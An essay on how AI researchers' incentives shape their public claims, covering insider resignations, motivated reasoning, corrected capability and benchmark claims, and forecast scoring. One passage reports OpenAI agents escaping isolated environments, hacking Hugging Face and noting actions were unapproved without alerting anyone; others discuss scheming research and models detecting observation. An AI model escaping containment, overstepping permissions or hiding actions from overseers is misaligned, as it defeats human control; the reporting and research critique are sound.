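Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in spring 2023 after about ten years there. On 1 May, The New York Times reported that he had left so that he could speak freely about AI's risks, and that part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton objected to any suggestion that he wanted to criticize Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and he told MIT Technology Review that he could not do that while Google was paying him.

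Hinton was 75 when he left Google and was finding technical work harder. In a 2025 podcast interview he said that he had mainly wanted to retire, and that Google had encouraged him to stay and work on safety. But he thought that people at large companies censor themselves because it feels wrong to damage the company they work for. By this account nobody ordered Hinton to keep quiet, so Google's contracts and emails would not show the pressure he felt.

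Geoffrey Hinton had already shortened his timeline for general-purpose AI and acknowledged the possibility of human extinction before he left Google. In March 2023, he told CBS News that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and now thought it might take 20 years or less. Asked whether AI could wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable". Two days after the Times reported his departure, he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. The main change after he left was that he spoke more often and more forcefully. Leaving seems to have removed a restraint on his emphasis rather than revealed a belief he had been hiding.

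### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

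Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers among his colleagues "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", though he heard the same people express fear in private. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, contrasted this with the usual criticism that the labs exaggerate danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. If Coxon is right, many insiders publicly understate how dangerous they think AI is.

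According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before their equity vests, and the whistleblower left after four. He said he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still held equity in OpenAI, but he was accusing OpenAI as well and said he was leaving the industry, so it is hard to explain his warning as salesmanship.

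Colleagues soon backed up part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI pursue the goals people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the software blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

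These replies support Coxon's report that people at Anthropic were afraid. They are also evidence against the idea that Anthropic was keeping such fears secret, since Hubinger and Marks stated theirs without resigning. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading labs. An employee's warning about AI in general fits that image, so it tests the company's tolerance less than a statement that a rival's model was safer would.

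Hours before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that for the first time he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). That month the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam warned that models were getting better at working out when someone was watching them, as The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) reported. People who had left and people who had stayed did not sound very different in September 2026, which suggests that employers weren't suppressing general warnings. But Sam Altman had spoken in similar terms only days earlier, and employees who agree with their chief executive take little risk, so their candour that month doesn't show what they could have said in a quieter year.

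### What a leaver can testify to

Coxon told the BBC that colleagues were frightened and were making back-up plans, including thoughts of buying rural property. Buying a remote house because of a belief is better evidence of that belief than answering a survey. But Coxon was describing other people's plans, and according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), some of them were only considering a purchase.

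The same article quotes two business leaders who dismissed Coxon. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. It is reasonable to object that experience in pretraining doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting catastrophes. The objection is weaker against Coxon's account of what colleagues told him, since he only needed to hear them. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, reportedly rejected the warnings too, having earlier called such claims "complete nonsense". Nvidia sells chips to the labs, so Huang would lose from a slowdown.

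Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not said what people should do about the danger. A warning can be true even if the person giving it has no remedy, but Coxon did favour one. He told the BBC that a slowdown would work only if it included China, and wrote that recent incidents had made agreements between American labs more viable.

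His evidence was weakest on Anthropic's conduct. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners in future. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, made a more direct accusation when he resigned weeks later. He wrote in The Atlantic that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" it was not taking the care he believed necessary, and that AI companies should learn from the layered safeguards of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Robinson's claims are easier to check than a forecast of extinction, because he had watched the practices he was criticizing and OpenAI's records could confirm or refute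 much of what he wrote.

Employees who speak anonymously don't have to give up their jobs, but readers learn less about them. In November 2026 more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed the labs' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff also feared executives would put profits first. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

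Several of these employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, which is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority. Marks was describing Anthropic, though, and the complaints may have come mostly from OpenAI. Executives could also be very worried and still press ahead, which could look like indifference to their subordinates. The sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell which company they worked for or how senior they were.

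### Yann LeCun

Most of the researchers known for leaving labs became more alarmed about AI, or at least more outspoken. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also left a large lab but stayed sceptical of the danger. In 2024, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told The Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." This view suited his employer, because Meta was then giving away the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how they behave, and strict safety laws could have prevented it from doing so.

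LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a startup and continued to dismiss warnings about the dangers of AI, which is evidence that he had not been dismissing them to please Meta. But leaving apparently freed him to be blunter about the company itself. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that the results Meta had published for its Llama 4 model were "fudged a little bit".

LeCun still had a financial interest in what he said, though. His startup soon raised about $1 billion to develop an alternative to large language models, which he considers a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. Investors have more reason to back it if they agree that today's leading systems will never become very powerful. But he probably did not adopt that opinion for the money, since he had held it for years at Meta while the company was spending heavily on language models.

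### Who leaves and who is heard

People who quit AI labs are a poor sample of their colleagues. Suppose a lab employs 1,000 people, 200 of whom fear a catastrophe. If 5% of the fearful and 0.5% of the others resign publicly, ten of the 14 who resign, or about 71%, will be fearful, compared with 20% of the staff. These numbers are invented, but the bias will arise wherever fear makes people more likely to quit or to say why they did.

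Public attention also biases which accounts people hear. Coxon's thread had 169 million views within five days, which paddo calculates was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. A researcher who leaves over a long commute and thinks the lab's safety work is fine will not reach an audience of that size. The people who stay are a biased sample too, since those who found the work intolerable have left and the rest have salaries to protect. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) found that many AI researchers, though not all, shared Coxon's concerns or a version of them, but it did not measure how many.

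People who leave AI companies often soon acquire a new stake in what they say about AI. Leike, who said that safety at OpenAI had taken a back seat to "shiny products", joined Anthropic within two weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI and would have a smaller audience if people thought such AI was far away. Both men may have been sincere. People tend to go where others share their opinions, so a new job may be a result of what they said rather than a reason for it. But their later statements no longer come from people who have just given up a stake.

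### Yoshua Bengio and motivated reasoning

Some biases stay with researchers when they leave a job, so leaving does not reveal them. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal, and no company was stopping him from discussing danger. Yet in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay, he described how hard he had found it to take the danger seriously. He had come across the arguments years earlier, but he wrote that accepting their conclusions meant questioning his own role and the value of his work. Researchers want to think they are contributing something good, and it is painful for them to consider that they may have contributed to something very destructive. He reconsidered the arguments after seeing ChatGPT's abilities, which arrived much sooner than he had expected.

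This is one of the clearest first-hand accounts of motivated reasoning in the field, and it was embarrassing to give. But it is reconstructed from memory, and someone who has changed their mind may remember an old opinion as a psychological failing even if it was reasonable given the evidence at the time. Before 2020, many careful researchers thought human-level AI was decades away, and anyone who believed that had reasons other than vanity to work on something else.

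The mechanism Bengio described can also work in the other direction. A researcher known for warnings has a reputation that depends on the danger being real, and may find reassuring results as unwelcome as Bengio once found alarming ones. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI and needs donors who share its concerns. But his new belief did not make him comfortable. He told Witt, in *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, that he had trouble sleeping and was particularly afraid of an AI engineering a lethal pathogen.

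### Advocates who soften their views

Safety advocates have accused one another of saying less than they believe. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Gabriel Alfour and Connor Leahy, who cofounded the AI safety company Conjecture, described reasoning they had heard from many people in the field. These people thought stopping progress towards AGI would be best but infeasible. They expected that asking for a stop would make them look extreme and reduce their influence over smaller measures, so they asked only for those and avoided saying anything false.

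Alfour and Leahy called this lying. In their view, people lie whenever they hide their beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever their intentions. They also thought it was bad strategy. An advocate who avoids an opinion because it sounds extreme helps to keep it sounding extreme and makes it harder for the next person to voice. If everyone waits for the opinion to become respectable, it never will, so these advocates help create the pluralistic ignorance they complain about.

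Their definition is too broad to be fair in every case. A lobbyist who wants labs to report accidents doesn't have to open each meeting by estimating the chance of extinction, any more than a campaigner for seat belts has to say whether cars should exist. But if a legislator asks how bad things could get and the lobbyist, who fears extinction, talks only about fraud, the legislator would have good reason to feel misled on learning what the lobbyist really thought.

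In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit MIRI, again urged people to say what they believe about the danger loudly and often, especially if they work in policy. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner, so they are more likely to accept a fear if the speaker treats it as sensible than if the speaker seems ashamed of it. As evidence, he cited the warm reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, among former officials who read it before publication. Soares had an interest in promoting the book. Authors also choose whom to ask for endorsements and print the favourable ones, so the reception shows that some influential readers tolerate blunt warnings, but not that bluntness persuades more people than restraint.

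Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known defence of moderation, having also stated the stronger view. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that "if it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He instead supported responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to hold back models above a certain level of danger until it has adequate safeguards. He saw these policies as a compromise with people who did not share his fears and would never agree to a general pause. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president, and Anthropic had just adopted such a policy, so his position was convenient for his family. But readers who disliked the compromise could see what he was giving up, which answers most of Alfour and Leahy's complaint.

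Moderates also reply that advocates have limited credibility, and that one who asks for something impossible may lose the chance to get something useful. The honest adviser in Morris's model faces the same trade-off. Moderates add that many of them sincerely hold moderate opinions. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% is candid in recommending careful testing, and would be overclaiming if they spoke with Soares's certainty. The main harm of strategic moderation is that it makes sincere moderation harder to believe, because outsiders cannot distinguish this researcher from one who privately says 50%.

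### The charge that alarm pays

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, described in her essay on AI timelines an organization that said AGI would probably arrive within 20 years and that it was keeping many of its reasons secret because they could help someone build AGI sooner. A colleague of hers called this a very good lie, since nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought that was the most likely explanation. She argued that short timelines attract money to people who say they can deal with the problem, and compared the fear of being overtaken by DeepMind or China with the alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation project.

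One of the readers who replied to her, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, agreed that technology executives probably inflate their forecasts but denied that this made secrecy suspicious. A physicist in the 1930s, for example, might have had good reason not to discuss in public whether an atomic bomb was possible. People can also work on an urgent scenario without expecting it to happen. Someone with a 5% chance of having Lyme disease should act quickly, because early treatment is cheap and delay is dangerous. Likewise, a safety researcher may plan for AGI within ten years while thinking it improbable, and outsiders can mistake the plan for a forecast.

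Others proposed ways to withhold reasoning without asking for blind trust. A forecaster could publish their probabilities and say how much of the reasoning they were withholding, or show it to someone both sides trust. Taylor's supporters could fairly ask why an organization would do neither if it wanted the public to believe it. Progress since 2019 has made a 20-year forecast look far more reasonable than she allowed, but a forecast can turn out to be right even if the hidden reasons for it were bad.

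In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues made a related complaint about published experiments on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan. Her trainers took this for an invented compound, but she might just have been naming two things she could see. Video recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, later showed that many of his signs copied what his teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues argued that work on scheming also gave too much weight to striking anecdotes, had too few control conditions, and used words such as "deceive" that assume the intention an experiment is supposed to test.

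Summerfield and his co-authors did not accuse anyone of bad faith. They thought most safety researchers were genuinely worried, and that worried people tend to over-interpret ambiguous behaviour. Many of the papers they discussed also came from a small, overlapping group of authors in a close community that already expected AGI soon. Summerfield and several of his co-authors worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that exists because ministers take such risks seriously, so self-interest does not easily explain their scepticism.

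*Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) gives a general defence of artificial tests for misbehaviour. Researchers deliberately produce a failure in the laboratory to study how it arises, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. Such a test can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs in normal use, and the complaint of Summerfield and colleagues is strongest when authors or journalists confuse the two.

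Evidence from outside such tests came in 2026. According to NPR, investigators found that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had escaped environments meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had followed one agent in hacking Hugging Face. Some agents described the actions as unapproved in their transcripts before going ahead, and none alerted a human. Nobody had designed this as a demonstration of scheming, so the objection about contrived scenarios does not apply. The agents' motives varied and were sometimes unclear, though, so the objection about interpretation remains. Ajeya Cotra, an outside investigator from the evaluation group METR, wrote that the hack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The outside investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which are both devoted to AI risk, so a sceptic could suspect that her estimate reflects the groupthink Summerfield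 and colleagues described. The escapes themselves are harder to dismiss, because OpenAI reported them too, despite having every reason to play them down.

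## Claims about what AI can do that were later corrected

Outsiders can sometimes check a researcher's claim about what an AI system does by rerunning a test or looking up whether a supposedly new result already existed. If the claim was wrong, they can also see how long the error lasted. They seldom learn why the researcher made the claim, and they can rarely check the researcher's own account of their motives.

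### Ten problems that other people had already solved

Paul Erdős left hundreds of mathematical problems when he died, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. He added that all of them had been open for decades.

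Bloom called the claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, but had not solved any itself. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. The false claim lasted no longer than a weekend.

Weil probably misread a colleague's post and, because the news was so welcome, did not check it. OpenAI raises money partly on the promise that its models will make scientific discoveries, and Weil's job was to deliver them. Lying would have been foolish, because the list was public and its owner could expose the lie in minutes. According to The Decoder, the researchers admitted their mistake and most of the posts disappeared.

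"Found solutions" can mean working out an answer or locating one in a library. LaCroix and colleagues argue that AI researchers often benefit from such double meanings, but "previously unsolved" was false under either meaning. One of their examples is harder to correct. In "chain-of-thought" prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. A well-known paper on the method left open whether the model was actually "reasoning", yet its title states that the method "Elicits Reasoning". A critic can call the title misleading but cannot refute it with a test, because the authors can say they meant only the intermediate steps.

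OpenAI's rivals quickly publicised its mistake. The Decoder quotes Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, calling it "embarrassing", while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said OpenAI had fallen for its own hype. Both had a commercial interest in the correction, but it was accurate.

### Scores from models the public did not get

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics on which most rival models scored around 2%. On 18 April 2025, two days after o3's public release, the research institute that built the test, Epoch AI, published a score closer to 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. No one outside OpenAI had checked the claim until then, almost four months after the announcement.

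The two scores came from different models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on a puzzle benchmark, said every released version was smaller. BusinessGhana reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI described the released model as better optimised for speed and everyday use. At the December launch, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said the score required "aggressive" settings, meaning the model used a great deal of computing power on each problem.

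Epoch AI added that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch's own test used 290. Luck in the choice of problems is unlikely to explain the gap of about 15 percentage points between the two scores, because the standard error of the difference would be a little under 4 points if both sets were equally hard.

The December figure may therefore have accurately described the system OpenAI tested. It became misleading when readers took it to describe the product they would be able to use. OpenAI gained four months of publicity from a score nobody could reproduce, though Chen's remark about the settings gave careful listeners a reason for caution.

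OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions except a set held back for checking. The Decoder reported that the public learned about the funding only on the day OpenAI announced its score, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open. But Epoch AI had kept the right to publish its own evaluations, and it used that right to publish a result that embarrassed OpenAI.

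When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that one version, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better answer. Meta disclosed in small print in the announcement that the entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation. Outsiders noticed within days, and when LMArena tested the version that developers could download, it ranked about 32nd. Dataconomy reports that Meta admitted advertising scores from a different version.

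Nine months later, LeCun admitted to the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers, which makes an honest mix-up less likely. LeCun was a senior insider, but he had not led the Llama 4 team and now had his own startup, so he had little to lose by criticizing the team.

Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified another way to raise a score without misreporting anything. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release. If 27 equally good models receive scores that vary by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, and LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, but the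 statistical point holds regardless.

### Real advances after a false claim

Some commentators drew conclusions from the Erdős episode about the technology as well as about OpenAI. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier" and that its model had merely regurgitated answers from the internet.

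Seven months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The October blunder was good evidence that Weil's post had not been checked, but weak evidence about what the next model could do. A reader who ignored OpenAI's later mathematical claims because of it would have been wrong about this one.

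On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The three withdrawals, 0.4% of the total, do not establish an error rate, because one day is too short for mathematicians to read hundreds of papers. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Readers of those papers do not need to trust OpenAI or wait for a referee.

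### Researchers who understated what AI could do

Bowman's warning about underclaiming concerned an error that develops more slowly, as accurate results go out of date. One of his examples was a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. Researchers kept citing this as a weakness of language systems in general long after newer models had become much better at ignoring the distraction. The error was in how later papers used the results, which Jia and Liang had reported correctly, so no journal had anything to retract.

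Bowman thought much of this underclaiming was well meant, since researchers wanted to distance themselves from hype. But he thought it would undermine critics' credibility with companies and leave the field unprepared for much stronger systems.

Bowman's argument also suited people who expected AI to advance quickly. He acknowledged financial support from Apple, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Schmidt's wife, Wendy. He also thanked Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, for comments, and later joined Anthropic. But anyone can check which models a paper tested and when they came out, so readers don't have to rely on Bowman's independence to assess his evidence.

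Some later sceptics went beyond citing old results and argued that a whole type of system lacked a particular ability. In February 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan* that large language models could not plan or check their own plans without outside help. The group had developed an alternative that pairs language models with separate plan-checking programs, so its research would benefit if people accepted the argument.

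Seven months later, members of the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview on block-stacking puzzles. It solved 97.8% of the standard ones, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier language model. When they disguised the puzzles by replacing the usual words with unrelated ones, o1-preview still solved 52.8%, while earlier models had solved almost none. Its accuracy fell to about 24% on puzzles that needed 20 to 40 steps.

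The researchers deserve credit for publishing the correction themselves. But sceptics can defend a claim with a narrow definition as easily as promoters can. These researchers classed o1-preview as a "large reasoning model" rather than a language model, so they could say that the original claim still stood. OpenAI had built o1-preview by training a language model to write out long chains of reasoning, and most readers of the title *LLMs Can't Plan* would have taken it to cover such a system.

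An accurate statement about today's systems can mislead readers who treat it as permanent. In March 2025 *Proof or Bluff?*, by Petrov and colleagues, reported that the leading models scored below 5% on proofs from that year's US mathematical olympiad. A later version added Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%. That July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. Petrov and colleagues had measured the models available to them, so they did not understate what AI could do, but people who cited the low scores in late 2025 as proof that AI could not do rigorous mathematics did.

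### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind made two statements in autumn 2026, a few weeks apart, about AI speeding up its own research, and they look like a claim and its correction. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

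According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google based the first finding on an internal index of its models' capabilities, which had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

The News International reports that AI wrote over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with around 75% AI involvement rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

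These findings are consistent with each other, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 for writing code and 80 for running experiments, interpreting them and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, the coding takes 5 days and the whole project takes 85. The lab completes projects only about 18% faster, and an index of its models' abilities might not show so small a change for some time.

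In an interview published by the Financial Times on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu attributed both Gemini's recent gains in ability and its faster pace of releases to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. Ten days earlier, he had said on the lab's podcast that AI agents already controlled part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and used it to run experiments. But he acknowledged that the lab was far from a complete cycle, in which AI could develop one generation after another without people.

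The two claims conflict much less than they appear to, because the safety report assessed whether progress had sped up, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining what had produced it. AI could be a major cause of progress even if progress were no faster than before. For example, if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to stay on its old trend. A lab can also release models more often without making each one a larger advance.

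The statements about why Gemini 4 Argon performed so well are harder to reconcile. Google's new model scored 53 on an index run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company's previous model of that class. In October the lab attributed Argon's above-trend result to computing power and organisation. In November its chief named recursive self-improvement as one of the main reasons for the gains of recent months, which included Argon. Several causes could have contributed, and agents that run experiments also make computing power more useful. But the emphasis changed, and the two statements give different impressions of how much AI had contributed.

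Each emphasis suited its setting, since modest claims help in a safety report and investors had more reason to welcome the November version. The Next Web reported that Alphabet spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in one quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, and argued that DeepMind's strategy chief was replacing AGI with self-improvement as the justification for such spending.

New evidence from the weeks between the two statements could also explain the change, but Google has not said how much of the recent improvement came from automated research or what share of its computing power the agents control. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether October's statement was too weak, November's was too strong, or both were fair.

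METR, an outside evaluation group, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

That doesn't show that DeepMind underclaimed, because the two companies may use AI differently and METR did not measure DeepMind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers, which is a legitimate reason, but the redactions also stop outsiders from checking METR's estimate.

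### Whether funding changes what papers conclude

Individual cases cannot show whether company money generally makes AI papers more favourable, but medicine has better evidence on the effects of company funding. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by funding source. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to report that the treatment worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference.

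Research on AI has no well-established equivalent of these figures. Studies have found that papers funded by large technology companies attract more citations, but citations measure a paper's influence, not what it concludes. LaCroix and colleagues' analysis of AI language is philosophical and does not compare funded papers with unfunded ones.

Such a comparison would be difficult. A drug trial usually tests whether a treatment beats an alternative, so researchers can agree on what counts as a favourable result. An AI paper might introduce a model, expose a flaw or propose a new test, and a safety failure could embarrass one sponsor while helping another raise money. Companies also have better models and more computing power than universities, so their papers might report higher scores because their systems are better.

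Researchers could avoid most of these problems by comparing a developer's reported score for a released model with an outsider's score for the same model, using the same questions and settings. If developers' scores were consistently higher, better systems could not explain the difference. A study of o3 that ignored these conditions would have recorded a 15-point exaggeration, even though at least part of the gap came from testing a different model.

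### Why corrections do not add up to a rate

Counting corrected claims is an unreliable way to measure distortion because the count leaves out accurate claims and errors that nobody has caught. Suppose AI researchers make 1,000 claims about what their systems can do, of which 50 overstate the truth and 50 understate it. If critics catch 40% of the overclaims and 10% of the underclaims, they will publish 20 corrections of overclaims and 5 of underclaims. A reader of the list would think that overclaims were four times as common as underclaims, though they were equally common, and that 2.5% of claims were wrong instead of 10%. These numbers are invented, but any difference in how often critics catch the two kinds of error will skew their proportions in the list.

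Overclaims are probably easier to catch than underclaims. When a company announces a record score, it names a model and a test, and its rivals have the skill and motive to check. Bloom needed only his knowledge of his own website to catch an overclaim. To refute a claim that AI cannot do something, a critic has to produce a system that does it, and the only such system may belong to a lab that prefers to keep it secret. A lab that understates its progress by publishing nothing has made no claim for anyone to correct. Readers also tend to see a failed boast as dishonest and excessive caution as scientific modesty, so journalists have less of a story when a sceptic turns out to be wrong.

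Some differences make overclaims harder to catch than sceptical claims. Outsiders cannot test a boast about an unreleased model, as the o3 case showed, and may never be able to if the company releases something else. A public claim that AI will never do something can be tested against every later model. It is therefore uncertain whether overclaims are caught more often overall. The few famous cases cannot settle the question, because they became famous partly through the prominence of the people involved.

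For a fairer estimate, researchers would have to choose the claims before knowing which were wrong. They could list every benchmark score the main labs announced in one year and every statement in leading journals that current systems cannot do some task, then check a random sample from each list against the models available when each claim was made. This would still miss anything the labs chose not to publish.

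## Forecasts of AI progress and how they were revised

People can check a forecast about AI only if its date has arrived and the forecaster said clearly what would happen. Few public forecasts by people with a stake in AI meet both conditions.

### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires its exact wording, its date, the stated probability and the outcome. The probability matters because one miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave only a 50% chance. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% to an event that never happened scores 0.81, while one who gave it 50% scores 0.25.

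Under this rule, forecasters do best by saying what they believe. Suppose a lab leader privately thinks there is a 65% chance of AGI by a certain date. Saying 65% gives an expected score of about 0.23, where lower is better. Saying 95% gives about 0.32, because the leader would score very badly in the 35% of cases where AGI did not arrive. Outside forecasting contests, though, hardly anyone scores forecasts, so forecasters are seldom penalized for bold numbers.

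Vague definitions let a speaker avoid being wrong. In September 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, yet that autumn most code changes at Google DeepMind still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Those who had promised "AGI by 2026" and those who had called the promise absurd could each cite evidence that they were right.

### Whose code counts

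In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant.

In *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, Fore (2025) took Dario Amodei's prediction about AI-written code to mean all the code anyone produced. On that reading, he was far off. AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* puts the AI-written share at about 25% at Google in late 2024 and 30% at Microsoft in mid-2025.

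About seven months later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated, partly from private conversations with Anthropic staff, that AI wrote around half of the lines that the company merged into its shared code. Counting all useful code, including single-use scripts, might have brought the share close to 90%.

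Redwood Research interpreted "three to six months" as implying about a 65% chance of success within six months. The post claims a little over one "bit" of credit from Amodei for expecting the forecast to fail. One bit means giving twice as much probability to the actual outcome as Amodei did. His implied chance of failure was 35%, so the claim implies a competing estimate a little above 70%.

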